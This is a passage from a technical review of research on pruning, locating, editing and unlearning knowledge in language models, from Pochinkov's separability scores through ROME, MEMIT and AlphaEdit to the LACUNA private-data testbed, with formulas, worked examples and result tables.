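The results can be plotted as a curve, with accuracy on general text on the horizontal axis and accuracy on code on the vertical axis, both as fractions of their original values. The intact model is at the top right, and a model with no neurons left is near the bottom left. If each pruning step hurts both abilities equally, the points follow the straight diagonal, and the abilities don't separate. If code has its own neurons and pruning removes them all first, the curve drops straight to the bottom and then runs left.

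In his first experiments, in 2023, Pochinkov turned this picture into a single number:

separability = 100 × |1 − area|

Here "area" is the area under the curve, scaled so that the diagonal gives 1 and the full square gives 2. The diagonal therefore scores 0% and the rectangle 100%. The formula uses the absolute value so that it also covers the reverse experiment, which keeps code and removes everything else. There the curve bends the other way and the area approaches 2.

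In the 2024 results, the largest OPT model, with 6.7 billion weights, lost about 5% of its accuracy on general text when it lost 35% on code, and about 20% when it lost 80% on code. Straight lines through those two points give a scaled area of 0.37 and a score of 63%.

Pochinkov's own scores in 2023 were similar. For separating code from general text, larger models from OPT and Galactica (a Meta family trained on scientific text) scored roughly 65% to 75%, and smaller ones 45% to 65%. Separating Python from code in general was much harder. Larger models scored about 20% to 35% and smaller ones 0% to 20%, so selective pruning of the smallest models was barely better than random pruning.

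Pochinkov warned that the score depends on the pruning method as well as the model, so a low score may mean only that the method chose the wrong neurons. The general text also still contained some code, which would make the abilities look more entangled than they are. The scores also look too good because the area covers the whole curve, including points where the model is too damaged to be useful, whereas a developer would stop near the top right. Even there, a small change in average prediction can hide a large change in what the model can do. He also pointed out that people don't want next-token accuracy for its own sake.

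It is also unclear what pruning removes. Pochinkov and Schoots ask whether their models lost knowledge of programming or just the ability to handle text formatted as code. Either loss would lower accuracy on the forget set.

### Feed-forward and attention neurons

In 2023, Pochinkov found that feed-forward neurons were more specific to a task than the parts of attention heads. The later study tested this on four model families. The table shows the largest gap, in percentage points, between the loss on code and the loss on general text at any step:

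| Model | Pruning feed-forward neurons | Pruning attention neurons |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 59.6 | 28.4 |
| Galactica-1.3B | 52.4 | 41.7 |
| RoBERTa-355M | 58.3 | 41.5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 46.2 | 46.6 |

An attention neuron here is a single number inside a head, just before the head's output returns to the residual stream. Pruning single neurons of either type was more selective than pruning whole heads. This agrees with Li and Subramani's finding that different tasks share most of their important heads and blocks but fewer of their important MLP neurons.

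Pythia, the exception, is also the only family in the table trained without dropout, which switches off a random fraction of units at each training step. Pochinkov and Schoots had expected dropout to make abilities harder to separate, because a model that keeps losing units would learn to store information redundantly. They now suggest that dropout instead makes neurons more specialised, and propose adding it to attention neurons during training. But the four families also differ in their training data and other design choices, so a fair test would train the same model with and without dropout.

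The method deletes neurons by setting them to zero, which could also put attention at a disadvantage. Most feed-forward neurons normally rest at zero, but some attention neurons rest at a different value. Setting those to zero removes a constant that later layers may rely on for every kind of text. However, when Pochinkov replaced attention activations with their averages instead of zero in 2023, the results were much the same, so this probably explains little of the difference.

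### Close and distant subjects

Code and ordinary prose are far apart, while the subjects that matter for unlearning often have close neighbours. Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman (2024), in *Modularity in Transformers*, tested more of these combinations on Mistral 7B, an open language model with about 7 billion weights. They took 19 kinds of text and, for each, pruned MLP neurons until accuracy on it fell by about 20%. This took 3.4% of the neurons on average. They then tested the pruned model on the other 18 kinds of text and on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in many subjects. The table gives the accuracy that remained, as a percentage of the original:

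| Text to forget | Accuracy on it | Related material | Distant material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 78% | 75% (college biology exam) | 100% (code) |
| PubMed Central, medical papers | 79% | 65% (professional medicine exam) | 96% (code) |
| Stack Exchange, questions and answers | 77% | 76% (code) | 98% (biology) |
| FreeLaw, court opinions | 78% | 100% (professional law exam) | 99% (code) |

Performance hardly changed on distant subjects, but on related ones it often fell as much as on the target subject or more. The results are partly encouraging for unlearning, because pruning aimed at biology text also lowered scores on the biology exam, so it must have affected more than the model's ability to imitate biology texts. The 65% figure for the medicine exam understates the loss, since guessing alone gets about a quarter of four-option questions right.

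But pruning also reduces accuracy on subjects it did not target. Pruning for medical papers lowered accuracy on the college biology exam to 70%, a larger drop than pruning for biology text caused. Pruning for Stack Exchange, which has many programming questions, also reduced accuracy on code more than pruning for code reduced accuracy on Stack Exchange, where 86% remained. Pruning for philosophy papers reduced accuracy on European Parliament proceedings to 44%, far below the 78% that remained on the philosophy papers. This is hard to explain, but one possible reason is that both collections contain text in languages other than English.

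The legal result shows the opposite failure. After pruning, the model was much worse at predicting court opinions but answered just as many law questions correctly. Pruning had apparently removed something about how court opinions are written and left the model's knowledge of law intact. This would have looked like a success if forgetting had been measured only by how well the model predicted the target text.

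These tests also stop after a fairly small loss. In the same study, Pochinkov and colleagues pruned an image classifier until accuracy on a target class fell by 50% or 80%. Pruning was much less selective at 80%, probably because the attention layers, which they did not prune, still carried a strong signal about the class. Removing most of an ability seems to do much more damage to other abilities than removing the first part of it. The OPT curve also suggests this, since the first 35% of code loss came with a 5% loss of general accuracy, and the next 45% came with another 15%.

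Ordinary training therefore seems to leave broad, dissimilar abilities partly separable, but similar ones much less so. Han and colleagues found the same pattern in larger models, where disrupting small sets of neurons mostly harmed tasks from the same domain.

Some of this structure is present before training. Pochinkov and colleagues also scored the neurons of an untrained Mistral model with random weights and compared the top 1% for each kind of text. Similar texts, such as medical abstracts and medical papers, shared many of these neurons, and the pattern of overlaps correlated with that of the trained model. Training reduced most of the extreme overlaps but kept or increased those between similar subjects. The researchers take this as weak support for the idea that useful structure exists before training and that training refines it.

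A simpler explanation is that medical abstracts and medical papers contain many of the same words, so even a random network responds to them in similar ways. Overlap between lists of active neurons therefore partly measures how similar the texts are. Any claim about learned modules needs a comparison with an untrained network, though this control used only one set of random weights.

### When other parts take over

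Removal tests can also miss parts that matter, because the rest of the network may make up for their loss. Pochinkov and Schoots recalculate their scores after every step partly for this reason. They cite *The Hydra Effect* (2023), in which McGrath and colleagues describe how later layers can compensate for a switched-off layer.

Suppose a layer normally adds 3 units to the score of the correct next token and a later layer adds 1. Switching off the first layer removes 3 units. But the later layer now receives a stream that lacks the earlier contribution, and in response it adds 3 units instead of 1. In general,

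measured loss = direct contribution − compensation

which here is 3 − 2 = 1. The test would record a loss of 1 for a layer that had been contributing 3. With full compensation, the loss would be zero and the layer would look idle.

A backup that becomes active only after damage differs from ordinary redundancy, in which several layers supply the same information all the time. In the intact model, such a backup could have a low activation on the forget set, receive a low pruning score and survive. Recalculating the scores may find it once it becomes active. Pochinkov and Schoots found recalculating only slightly better than choosing all the neurons at once, so backups of this kind may not have mattered much for code. Alternatively, many of them may already have been active enough for the first round of scoring to find them.

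Testing parts in pairs would reveal some backups, but there are too many pairs to test them all. Mistral 7B has about 459,000 MLP neurons, which form roughly 100 billion pairs.

Removing parts of a model can also bring a behaviour back. In 2023, Pochinkov pruned OPT-1.3B to make its text less toxic. Average toxicity fell at first but rose again with further pruning. He also saw sudden recoveries in accuracy and suggested that pruning had deleted neurons that suppressed a concept, which made the concept available again.

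Choosing carefully when to stop removing neurons seems to avoid this problem. Pochinkov and Schoots removed 6.5% of GPT-2 Large's attention neurons, and the share of toxic comments it generated fell from 3.5% to 0.3%. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error for which lower is better, rose only from 18.0 to 18.5. In the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2, removing 0.5% of both kinds of neuron reduced the toxic share from 1.5% to zero, while the MMLU score fell from 33.6 to 33.0. But these models rarely wrote toxic text to begin with, and neither result shows whether the behaviour would return with further training, which Pochinkov and Schoots did not test because of the cost.

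### Looking for groups of neurons

Scoring neurons one at a time does not show which of them work together. MoEfication, which Zhengyan Zhang and others introduced in 2022, divides the neurons in each feed-forward block into equal-sized clusters with similar input weights. Neurons with similar weights tend to be active at the same time, so the model can save computation by running only the clusters it needs for each input. The name refers to mixture-of-experts models, which are built with such groups.

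Pochinkov and colleagues checked whether the neurons they had selected for each subject were concentrated in a few of these clusters. In Mistral they were, and more so than in the untrained model. The concentration was clearest in the early and late layers. In the middle layers, a neuron's cluster was a poorer guide to its subject. Features there are probably more abstract and more widely shared. This analysis compared two ways of grouping neurons, and the study did not remove whole clusters.

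Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, found that neurons mainly specialise in one function and that neurons with the same function can be grouped into modules. These modules became stable early in pre-training, before the individual neurons did. The researchers suggest that functions are first divided broadly among modules and that the details develop later. If so, changing that division after training may be harder than shaping it at the start.

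Csordás and colleagues freeze a trained network and give every weight a switch. They then train only the switches to perform one task, with a penalty for each one left on. The weights that stay on form a mask for that task. Switching off those weights in the original network tests whether that task and others depend on them. With this method, they found that their small networks had learned the same addition twice, in separate weights. A mask identifies weights by their effect on the answer, which is a clear advantage over activation scores. But each task requires its own training run, and the mask is only one set of weights sufficient for the task, so another set might perform it after the first is removed.

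Recent searches cover whole language models. In *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) sorted the MLP neurons of Qwen2.5 models into modules that could span any number of layers, while also sorting a set of prompts into matching groups. Their algorithm moves one neuron or prompt at a time to maximize the average activation within matching groups while keeping the groups similar in size. With 15 modules, a simple classifier using only the activity of each module could identify which of seven categories a prompt belonged to, such as mathematics or translation, with about 82% accuracy.

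The accuracy is weak evidence that these particular modules are real, because standard clustering methods reached about 80% with 20 modules. The method also assigns every neuron to exactly one module, so the modules cannot overlap, even when a neuron serves both mathematics and translation. Yu and colleagues do not report switching off any module, which would have shown how much the others depended on it.

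Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, used pruning to find which parts of three Llama-family models mattered for various datasets. They linked the datasets to cognitive skills and grouped parts that served similar skills into communities. The communities had distinct mixtures of skills, but these did not match standard categories such as memory or language. They then intervened by fine-tuning only the community that matched a particular skill, rather than switching it off. Its weights changed more than those of a random selection of parts of the same size, but accuracy was not clearly better. Fine-tuning the whole model worked best.

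This is evidence against using such communities to guide fine-tuning, but weaker evidence about the effects of removing them. A model might store a skill mostly in one set of parts and still be able to learn more of it in another. To test separability, Bhandari and colleagues would have had to switch off a community and compare the damage to its own skills with the damage to other skills.

### Dividing the weights themselves

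Neurons and heads are convenient parts to remove, but the model's own divisions may run across them. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, use an algorithm to look for better parts. Their method, called adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), approximates each weight matrix *W* as a sum of very simple matrices:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each component responds to one direction in the input, *v*, and adds to one direction in the output, *u*. There can be more components than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for features in superposition. Removing one component changes the output for an input *x* to

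(W − uvᵀ)x = Wx − (v · x)u

If *x* has nothing along *v*, the output stays exactly the same. Removing a whole neuron, by contrast, affects every input that activates it.

A second network estimates which components the model needs for each token. Training keeps the number it marks as needed as low as possible, while requiring that all the others can be removed, wholly or partly and in any combination, without changing the model's output. There are too many combinations to test them all, so VPD searches for the ones that change the output most. This search should detect components that can substitute for each other, which tests that remove one component at a time miss.

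Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. In the attention layers, components typically spanned several heads. This may help explain why whole heads look so general in pruning experiments, since one head could contain pieces of several specialised computations. As a proof of concept, Bushnaq and colleagues also edited components by hand to change how the model predicts emoticons. Emoticon prediction is a much narrower target than coding or biology, and the model is about a hundredth the size of Mistral 7B.

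VPD may not work as well in larger models. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) compared it with their own method, which ties each weight component to a feature in the model's activations. They showed a language model five text examples, four of which activated the same component, and asked it to pick the odd one out. For one weight matrix in Gemma-2-2B, it was right 20% of the time with VPD's components, the same as guessing, and 62% of the time with components from their own method. VPD's components were also more redundant. The tokens that activated any two of them had an average overlap of 0.44, compared with 0.03 for the other method.

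Cao and colleagues tested a competitor to their own method, and they applied that competitor to one matrix at a time rather than to a whole model. Their test measures whether a component has a recognisable meaning, not whether it can be removed cleanly. A component could respond to a confusing mixture of texts and still be the only part a particular ability needs.

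## Locating a fact in the weights and editing it there

Pruning neurons works best on broad abilities such as coding. A developer may want to change something much smaller, such as a model's answer when someone asks which city the Space Needle is in. The usual approach is to find the layers that supply the fact, a step called localization, and then rewrite a few of their weights. This assumes that a fact has a location in the network and that this location is the best place to edit it. Neither assumption has held up as well as the early results suggested.

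### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced the standard way to find a fact, which they call causal tracing. They treat a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "the Space Needle", "is in the city of" and "Seattle". The method runs the model three times on a prompt that contains the subject and the relation:

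1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally, and the researchers save all its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for the subject's tokens, which usually makes the model lose the answer.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but reset one activation vector, at one token and one layer, to its value from the clean run.

The indirect effect of that vector is the correct object's probability in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run. A large effect means the model uses information in the vector to produce the answer.

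Meng and colleagues averaged this effect over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points, and restoring a single vector, at layer 15 on the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of them. The effect was also strong in the final layers at the last token of the prompt, as expected, since the model predicts the answer there. The strong effect in the middle layers at the subject's last token was a new finding. The MLP blocks seemed to be responsible for it, since restoring their output there recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

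From these results, Meng and colleagues proposed that MLP blocks in the middle layers retrieve properties of the subject and add them to the residual stream, and that attention later copies these properties to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store a given fact equally well, which matters for whether tracing can guide an edit.

### A weight matrix as a memory

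The second matrix of an MLP block, *W*, turns the block's hidden activations into the vector that the block adds to the residual stream. Meng and colleagues treat *W* as a memory that links keys to values. The key *k* is the set of hidden activations for a particular subject, and the value *v* is an output vector that encodes what the model knows about that subject. Multiplying the key by *W* approximately retrieves the value (*Wk* ≈ *v*). All the pairs share the same weights, so no individual entry of *W* holds a single fact.

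To change a fact, one needs a new matrix *W′* that gives the new value for *k* exactly while changing the values for existing keys as little as possible, as measured by the total squared error. This problem has an exact solution, which Meng and colleagues call Rank-One Model Editing (ROME):

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- *W* is the original second matrix of the chosen MLP block, and *W′* is the edited one.
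- *k* is the key for the subject. ROME computes it at the subject's last token and averages it over 50 short random texts placed before the subject.
- *v* is the new value. A numerical search finds a vector that makes the model give the new object when it replaces the block's output at that token. The search also tries to preserve the model's continuation of "[subject] is a", so that the subject otherwise stays the same.
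- *C* equals KKᵀ, where the columns of *K* are the existing keys. It measures how strongly keys tend to point in each direction, and ROME estimates it from Wikipedia text. *C⁻¹* is its inverse.
- Λ is the difference between the new and old values, scaled so that W′k equals *v* exactly.
- The symbol ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, so that Λ times the row gives a matrix of the same size as *W*.

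As a small example of the update, let *W* and *C* both be the 2 × 2 identity matrix, so that every key initially returns itself, and suppose we want the key *k* = (1, 0) to return *v* = (0, 1). The old value is (1, 0), so *v* − *Wk* = (−1, 1). The denominator is 1, so Λ = (−1, 1). The new matrix has rows (0, 0) and (1, 1), and it sends *k* to (0, 1). The key (0, 1) is at right angles to *k* and still returns itself. But the key (0.6, 0.8), which overlaps with *k*, now returns (0, 1.4) instead of itself.

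For any other key *q*, the output changes by

(v − Wk) × (kᵀC⁻¹q) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The fraction is 0 for the key (0, 1) and 0.6 for the key (0.6, 0.8). The side effects of an edit therefore depend on how much other keys overlap with the edited one, and they are largest for subjects that the model represents similarly to the edited subject.

The matrix *C* reduces overlap that comes only from directions common to most keys. Suppose an edit targets the key *k* = (1, 1), and another subject has the key *q* = (1, 0), which shares the first direction. If *C* is the identity, the edit changes the output for *q* half as much as for *k*. If keys are generally much larger along the first direction, so that *C* has 100 and 1 on its diagonal, the output for *q* changes only about 1% as much. The edit then acts mainly through the second direction, which distinguishes the two subjects. *C* helps less when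 two subjects differ only slightly.

ROME edits a fact by adding the product of a column vector and a row vector to one weight matrix, which leaves a recognisable pattern in the weights. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes how to use that pattern to identify the edited layer.

### How well single edits work

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their collection of 21,919 false statements, such as "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine". They edited the model to accept one statement at a time and then measured three things. The first was how often the new object became more probable than the old one. They repeated this test with paraphrased prompts. They also asked about neighbouring subjects, for which the old object is correct, and measured how often it remained more probable. The table compares ROME with fine-tuning a single layer:

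| Model and method | New statement | Paraphrases | Neighbouring subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with small weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |
| GPT-J, unedited | 16.3% | 18.6% | 83.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0% | 96.6% | 10.3% |
| Fine-tuning with small weight changes | 99.6% | 47.9% | 78.6% |
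| ROME | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% |

Ordinary fine-tuning also changed the answers for many neighbouring subjects. Limiting the size of the weight changes protected those answers, but then the edit often failed on paraphrases. ROME did well on both neighbouring subjects and paraphrases. After the Curie edit, for example, two competing methods also made the model describe the physicist Robert Millikan as a medical scientist, while ROME left the model's description of his field unchanged.

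The last column understates ROME's side effects because the score only shows which object is more probable, not by how much. In GPT-J, a single edit cut the correct object's average lead for neighbouring subjects from 7.3 percentage points to 5.2. People who compared generated texts also found ROME's somewhat less fluent than those from cautious fine-tuning.

Edits also work in only one direction. Changing the model's answers about the Space Needle does not change its answer to a question about Seattle's most famous landmark, so changing both takes two edits. This is inconvenient when correcting a mistake and more serious when removing a secret, because the secret may still appear in answers to the reverse question.

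### Many edits in one matrix

ROME edits one fact at a time, and later edits can interfere with earlier ones. In the example, the first edit changed the value for the key (0.6, 0.8) from (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 1.4). If we use ROME again to restore the original value, the new Λ is (0.6, −0.6). But the first key, (1, 0), now returns (0.36, 0.64) instead of (0, 1), so the second edit has undone 36% of the first. The key (0, 1), whose value the first edit didn't change, now returns (0.48, 0.52).

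Meng and others developed MEMIT to edit many facts at once. It also spreads the changes over several layers, which is its only difference from ROME when editing a single fact. Because MEMIT solves for many facts together, it can account for overlaps between their keys, so that one edit need not undo another.

AlphaEdit, which Fang and others published in 2025, builds on both methods and adds explicit protection for other facts. It restricts each change to the null space of the knowledge to be preserved, meaning the directions perpendicular to all the protected keys. Suppose we repeat the first edit but protect the key (0.6, 0.8). Removing the part of (1, 0) that lies along the protected key leaves (0.64, −0.48). An edit along this direction, suitably scaled, maps (1, 0) to (0, 1) and leaves the output for (0.6, 0.8) unchanged. However, it also changes the output for the key (0, 1) to (0.75,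 0.25), whereas plain ROME did not affect that output. If we protect (0, 1) as well, no edit is possible, because the two protected keys span both dimensions.

Real MLP blocks have thousands of dimensions, so there is usually much more room to edit one fact without changing others. But there is least room when the other facts have keys that closely resemble the target's, which is also when a developer needs it most.

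### Does tracing show where to edit?

Meng and colleagues also ran ROME at different layers and tokens. Edits worked best at the subject's last token in the middle layers, where the tracing effects had peaked. The researchers took this as evidence that the model stores facts there, but they had compared averages over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, asked whether tracing a particular fact shows where to edit it.

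They took 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly and measured the tracing effect of its MLP layers for each one, restoring five adjacent layers at a time. They then used ROME to edit each fact at nine different layers. If *o′* is the new, false object, the success of an edit is

(P_after(o′) − P_before(o′)) / (1 − P_before(o′))

which is 1 when the edit makes the new object certain. If a fact should be edited where it is stored, an edit at layer 6 ought to work better for facts that tracing finds near layer 6. Hase and colleagues found no such relationship. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%. Many facts seemed to be stored at layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range that ROME and MEMIT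 normally edit, yet edits inside that range still worked.

ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last. That leaves little variation for tracing to explain, and most of the 94.7% presumably comes from ROME's failure at the last layer. But the same conclusion held in tests with more variation. Hase and colleagues tried four editing methods on five versions of the task, including one that erased the correct answer without supplying a new one. On average, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

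An edit in one layer may override information that the model accumulates in others. Suppose three layers each add 1 unit in favour of "Seattle", and an edit elsewhere adds 5 units in favour of "Paris". The model now answers "Paris", but the three original contributions are still there. This would be good enough for correcting an outdated fact but not for removing private information, because anything that weakened the new contribution could bring the old answer back. A high editing score doesn't show whether a fact has been removed or only overridden.

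A successful edit is therefore also weak evidence of where a fact is stored, although researchers often use edits to confirm a localization. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, examine this problem in edits to a model's internal representations. Hase and colleagues still consider tracing useful for understanding how information moves through a model, and tracing correctly identified the subject's last token as a good place to edit. Their experiments covered only short English statements and models with at most 6 billion weights, so the results might not hold for other kinds of knowledge.

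### Searching for memorised text

Testing localization directly requires an example whose location is already known. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, created such examples. They collected 156 sentences that their models had never seen, defining things that became prominent in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. For each sentence, they randomly chose a small share of the model's MLP neurons and trained only the output weights of those neurons until the model had memorised the sentence. They then tested whether five localization methods could find those neurons.

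The table gives the share of trained neurons that each method found in Pythia-2.8B when 1% of the neurons held the sentence. Each method could select either 1% or 5% of the neurons in every layer:

| Method | Found in the top 1% | Found in the top 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete, learned on/off switches | 34.3% | 72.1% |
| Slimming, learned dimmer switches | 37.0% | 61.5% |
| Integrated gradients | 11.6% | 23.9% |
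| Switching off one neuron at a time | 10.6% | 21.4% |
| Size of activations | 7.8% | 30.5% |
| Random choice | 1.0% | 5.0% |

Every method beat chance, and the two best were adapted from network pruning. They learn a switch for every neuron at once to find a small set that can still reproduce the sentence. Removing neurons one at a time did much worse, likely in part because it cannot detect neurons that matter only in combination. Tests on whole layers have the same weakness.

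For a second test, Chang and colleagues found text the models had memorised during ordinary pretraining, with 505 sequences for each of two Pythia models and 105 for GPT-2 XL. These included famous quotations and the digits of pi. Since nobody knows where the models store these sequences, the researchers switched off the neurons each method selected and checked whether the model forgot the target sequence but remembered the others. They did not retrain the weights, because retraining can succeed even when it targets the wrong ones.

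The two tests ranked the five methods in the same order. Switching off the 0.5% of neurons in Pythia-6.9B that Hard Concrete selected made the model forget 57.7% of the target sequence's tokens on average. But with every method, it was hard to erase one sequence without damaging the other memorised sequences. The model also used the selected neurons for those other memories.

*Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) examined unlearning methods that update only the weights thought to hold the unwanted knowledge. Its controlled experiments contradicted the assumption that finding and changing particular weights makes unlearning effective. This extends the conclusion of Hase and colleagues from replacing facts to removing them. However, both studies relied on localization methods that may have identified the wrong weights, so neither could show how well unlearning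 would work with the correct ones.

### Private data in known weights

*LACUNA*, a testbed published in July 2026, was designed to fill this gap. It trains two open OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, on the personal details of invented people. It controls which weights learn those details, so the correct location is known before any unlearning begins.

The researchers divided 1,200 synthetic profiles into six groups. They assigned each group a random 5% of the weights outside the input embeddings, the normalisation layers and the last two transformer blocks, with no overlap between groups. Training on a group's profiles changed only that group's weights. Training on ordinary text could change all the weights, which kept the models' general abilities largely intact. Shares of 1% or 2% were too small for the models to memorise the profiles reliably.

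Three groups then became the forget set and three the retain set. The tests covered e-mail addresses, phone numbers, birth cities and driver's licence numbers, with 100 profiles to forget and 100 to retain for each type of information. LACUNA compares four unlearning methods:

- AlphaEdit edits the second MLP matrix in layers 4 to 8.
- MemFlex uses training gradients to find parts of the model where the data to forget and the data to keep differ, and changes only those parts.
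- SimNPO fine-tunes the model to make the unwanted answers less likely, and pushes hardest on those it still considers probable.
- OracleGrad receives the correct location. It trains the model to do worse on the forget set and well on the retain set, but can change only the weights assigned to the forget groups.

To measure precision, the researchers give every weight a score based on how unlearning changed it, such as the size of the change or the extent to which it reversed the earlier training. They then calculate the probability that a random weight from the forget groups has a higher score than a random weight from outside. A result of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They try several scores and report the most favourable one for each method. These are the results for e-mail addresses, along with the share of answer tokens that the model still got right on the forget set:

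| Method | Precision, 1B | Precision, 7B | Still correct, 1B | Still correct, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 0.500 | 63.2% | 37.1% |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 0.500 | 36.8% | 1.6% |
| SimNPO | 0.515 | 0.512 | 17.7% | 9.8% |
| OracleGrad | 0.915 | 0.911 | 1.6% | 1.6% |

The three real methods had precision scores at or barely above chance, and the scores were almost the same for the other types of information. A method could behave well on the forget set without being precise. In the 7B model, MemFlex suppressed e-mail addresses as thoroughly as OracleGrad did, even though it did not concentrate its changes on the right weights at all.

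The methods differed once the researchers tried to recover the information. They fine-tuned each unlearned model on profiles of other people, then asked it about the 100 people it should have forgotten. A profile counted as leaked if the model revealed the information at least once in 200 attempts. For e-mail addresses, AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked a large share of these profiles, SimNPO leaked fewer, and OracleGrad leaked the fewest.

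But SimNPO was as resistant as OracleGrad for phone numbers and driver's licences, even though its precision was just as poor. Under MemFlex, the 7B model leaked no phone numbers, which LACUNA treats as an isolated exception. The few profiles whose licence numbers leaked under SimNPO were the same ones that leaked under OracleGrad, so some people's details may be harder to remove. Resistance to this fairly mild attack therefore did not require precision.

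The advantage on e-mail addresses may not come entirely from precision either, because OracleGrad and SimNPO also have different training objectives. A fairer comparison would apply OracleGrad's objective to an equally large but incorrect set of weights. If that version leaked much more, the advantage would clearly come from the location of the weights.

LACUNA's main limitation is that it fixes the storage location by design. The target weights are scattered at random through the model, and AlphaEdit and MemFlex cannot match such a pattern because they work on whole matrices or modules. Their precision was no better when the researchers looked only inside the parts these methods could edit. More importantly, LACUNA stored information about the people to forget and the people to retain in separate weights from the start. In an ordinary model, the same weights might hold both, and then even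 perfect knowledge of the location would not allow clean removal. LACUNA shows that precision can help when knowledge has its own location, but it leaves open whether naturally learned facts have one.

### Damage to related facts

The same experiments give recent evidence about the side effects of editing. AlphaEdit is meant to protect other knowledge, and by general measures it did. It changed scores on MMLU, the multiple-choice exams used earlier to test pruned models, by less than half a percentage point. But it badly damaged the profiles the model was meant to keep. After one test that aimed to remove birth cities from the 7B model, the model still got 46.5% of the tokens right in the answers it was meant to forget, and only 41.8% in the answers it was meant to keep.

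The researchers found that AlphaEdit could not separate forget and retain data when both used the same question-and-answer format, because their activations overlapped too much. Stronger settings damaged both sets almost equally. This is the problem from the two-dimensional example, in which a protected key close to the target leaves little room for the edit. It occurred even though the researchers had made the task easier by always using different types of information for the two sets, since some methods did poorly when the types matched.

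These results also reflect many successive edits, so the damage could have built up along the way. AlphaEdit processed facts in batches of five in the 1B model and one at a time in the 7B model. There was no comparison with a single edit, so the share of the damage due to accumulation is unknown.

In the 7B model, SimNPO preserved the retained profiles perfectly when the questions used their original wording, but it lowered MMLU scores by 25 to 31 percentage points, depending on the type of information removed. OracleGrad never lowered them by more than 1.5 points. SimNPO's tuned settings may partly explain this drop, since its MMLU losses in the 1B model were below 3 points. A developer would have needed MMLU to detect SimNPO's damage in the 7B model and the retain set to detect AlphaEdit's.

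A model can also score high on accuracy despite being damaged. After editing with MemFlex, the 1B model still got 98% of the answer tokens right for retained profiles in the e-mail test, but the probability it gave to the complete correct answers averaged 1.7%, compared with 99.9% under OracleGrad. The correct token was usually still the most likely one, but its probability was much lower than before.

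### Knowledge that nobody placed

Evidence from naturally learned knowledge supports localization more than the studies of individual facts do. In *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for weight vectors that correspond to recognisable concepts in two open language models. They projected the vectors onto the vocabulary, which shows what words each vector promotes, and built a benchmark of several hundred concepts. Existing unlearning methods hardly changed these vectors and mostly suppressed their effect when the model ran. Directly disabling the vectors removed the associated knowledge and made the model less vulnerable to attempts to extract it.

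This agrees with the e-mail results in LACUNA, but here the location was not chosen artificially. However, the benchmark contains only concepts for which a clear vector could be found, so it does not measure how much of a model's knowledge is stored this neatly.

Localization may also be more useful for choosing a region than for finding a single fact. Ko, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Identity Lives*, studied vision-language models fine-tuned on profiles of particular people. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, causal tracing suggested that MLP blocks used a person's name mainly in layers 0 to 5 and a face in layers 7 to 12. To test whether these blocks also stored the information, they copied weights from the fine-tuned model into the original model, which had not been trained on the profiles. Copying only the MLP weights restored 79% of the effect of copying both MLP and attention weights, and most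 of the gain came from early and middle layers. Copying only the attention weights restored 58%. These figures total well over 100%, so some of the information was available from either set of weights.

They then restricted unlearning to the MLP layers with the largest average tracing effects. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the share of answers that revealed a fact about the people to forget fell from 84% to 36%, while accuracy on the people to retain fell from 83.4% to 74.9%. A standard method that used the same forget data without restricting the layers reduced these figures to 60% and 73.5%. The new method also trained the model to keep describing visible details in the same photographs, such as hair and clothing, so the choice of layers explains only part of the improvement. Ko and colleagues report separate tests in which restricting the layers reduced collateral damage.

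This is consistent with the results of Hase and colleagues, who also found that the choice of layer mattered a great deal, but whose attempt to choose a different layer for each fact failed. The profiles in the image experiments also came from a recent round of fine-tuning, which may have left them more concentrated than facts that appear repeatedly throughout pretraining.

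## Removing knowledge or behaviour through feature directions

Localization methods identify the weights that store a fact. Feature-direction methods instead work on the residual stream and do not require knowing where the model stores the fact. If a model represents a subject or behaviour as a direction *d*, removing the component along *d* should stop later layers from using it. A developer can remove this component from the activations while the model runs, or change the weights so that no block writes along *d*.

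### Projection, clamping and weight changes

For a direction *d* of length 1, the product h · d measures how strongly the feature is present in an activation vector *h*. Projection removes exactly that much:

h′ = h − (h · d)d

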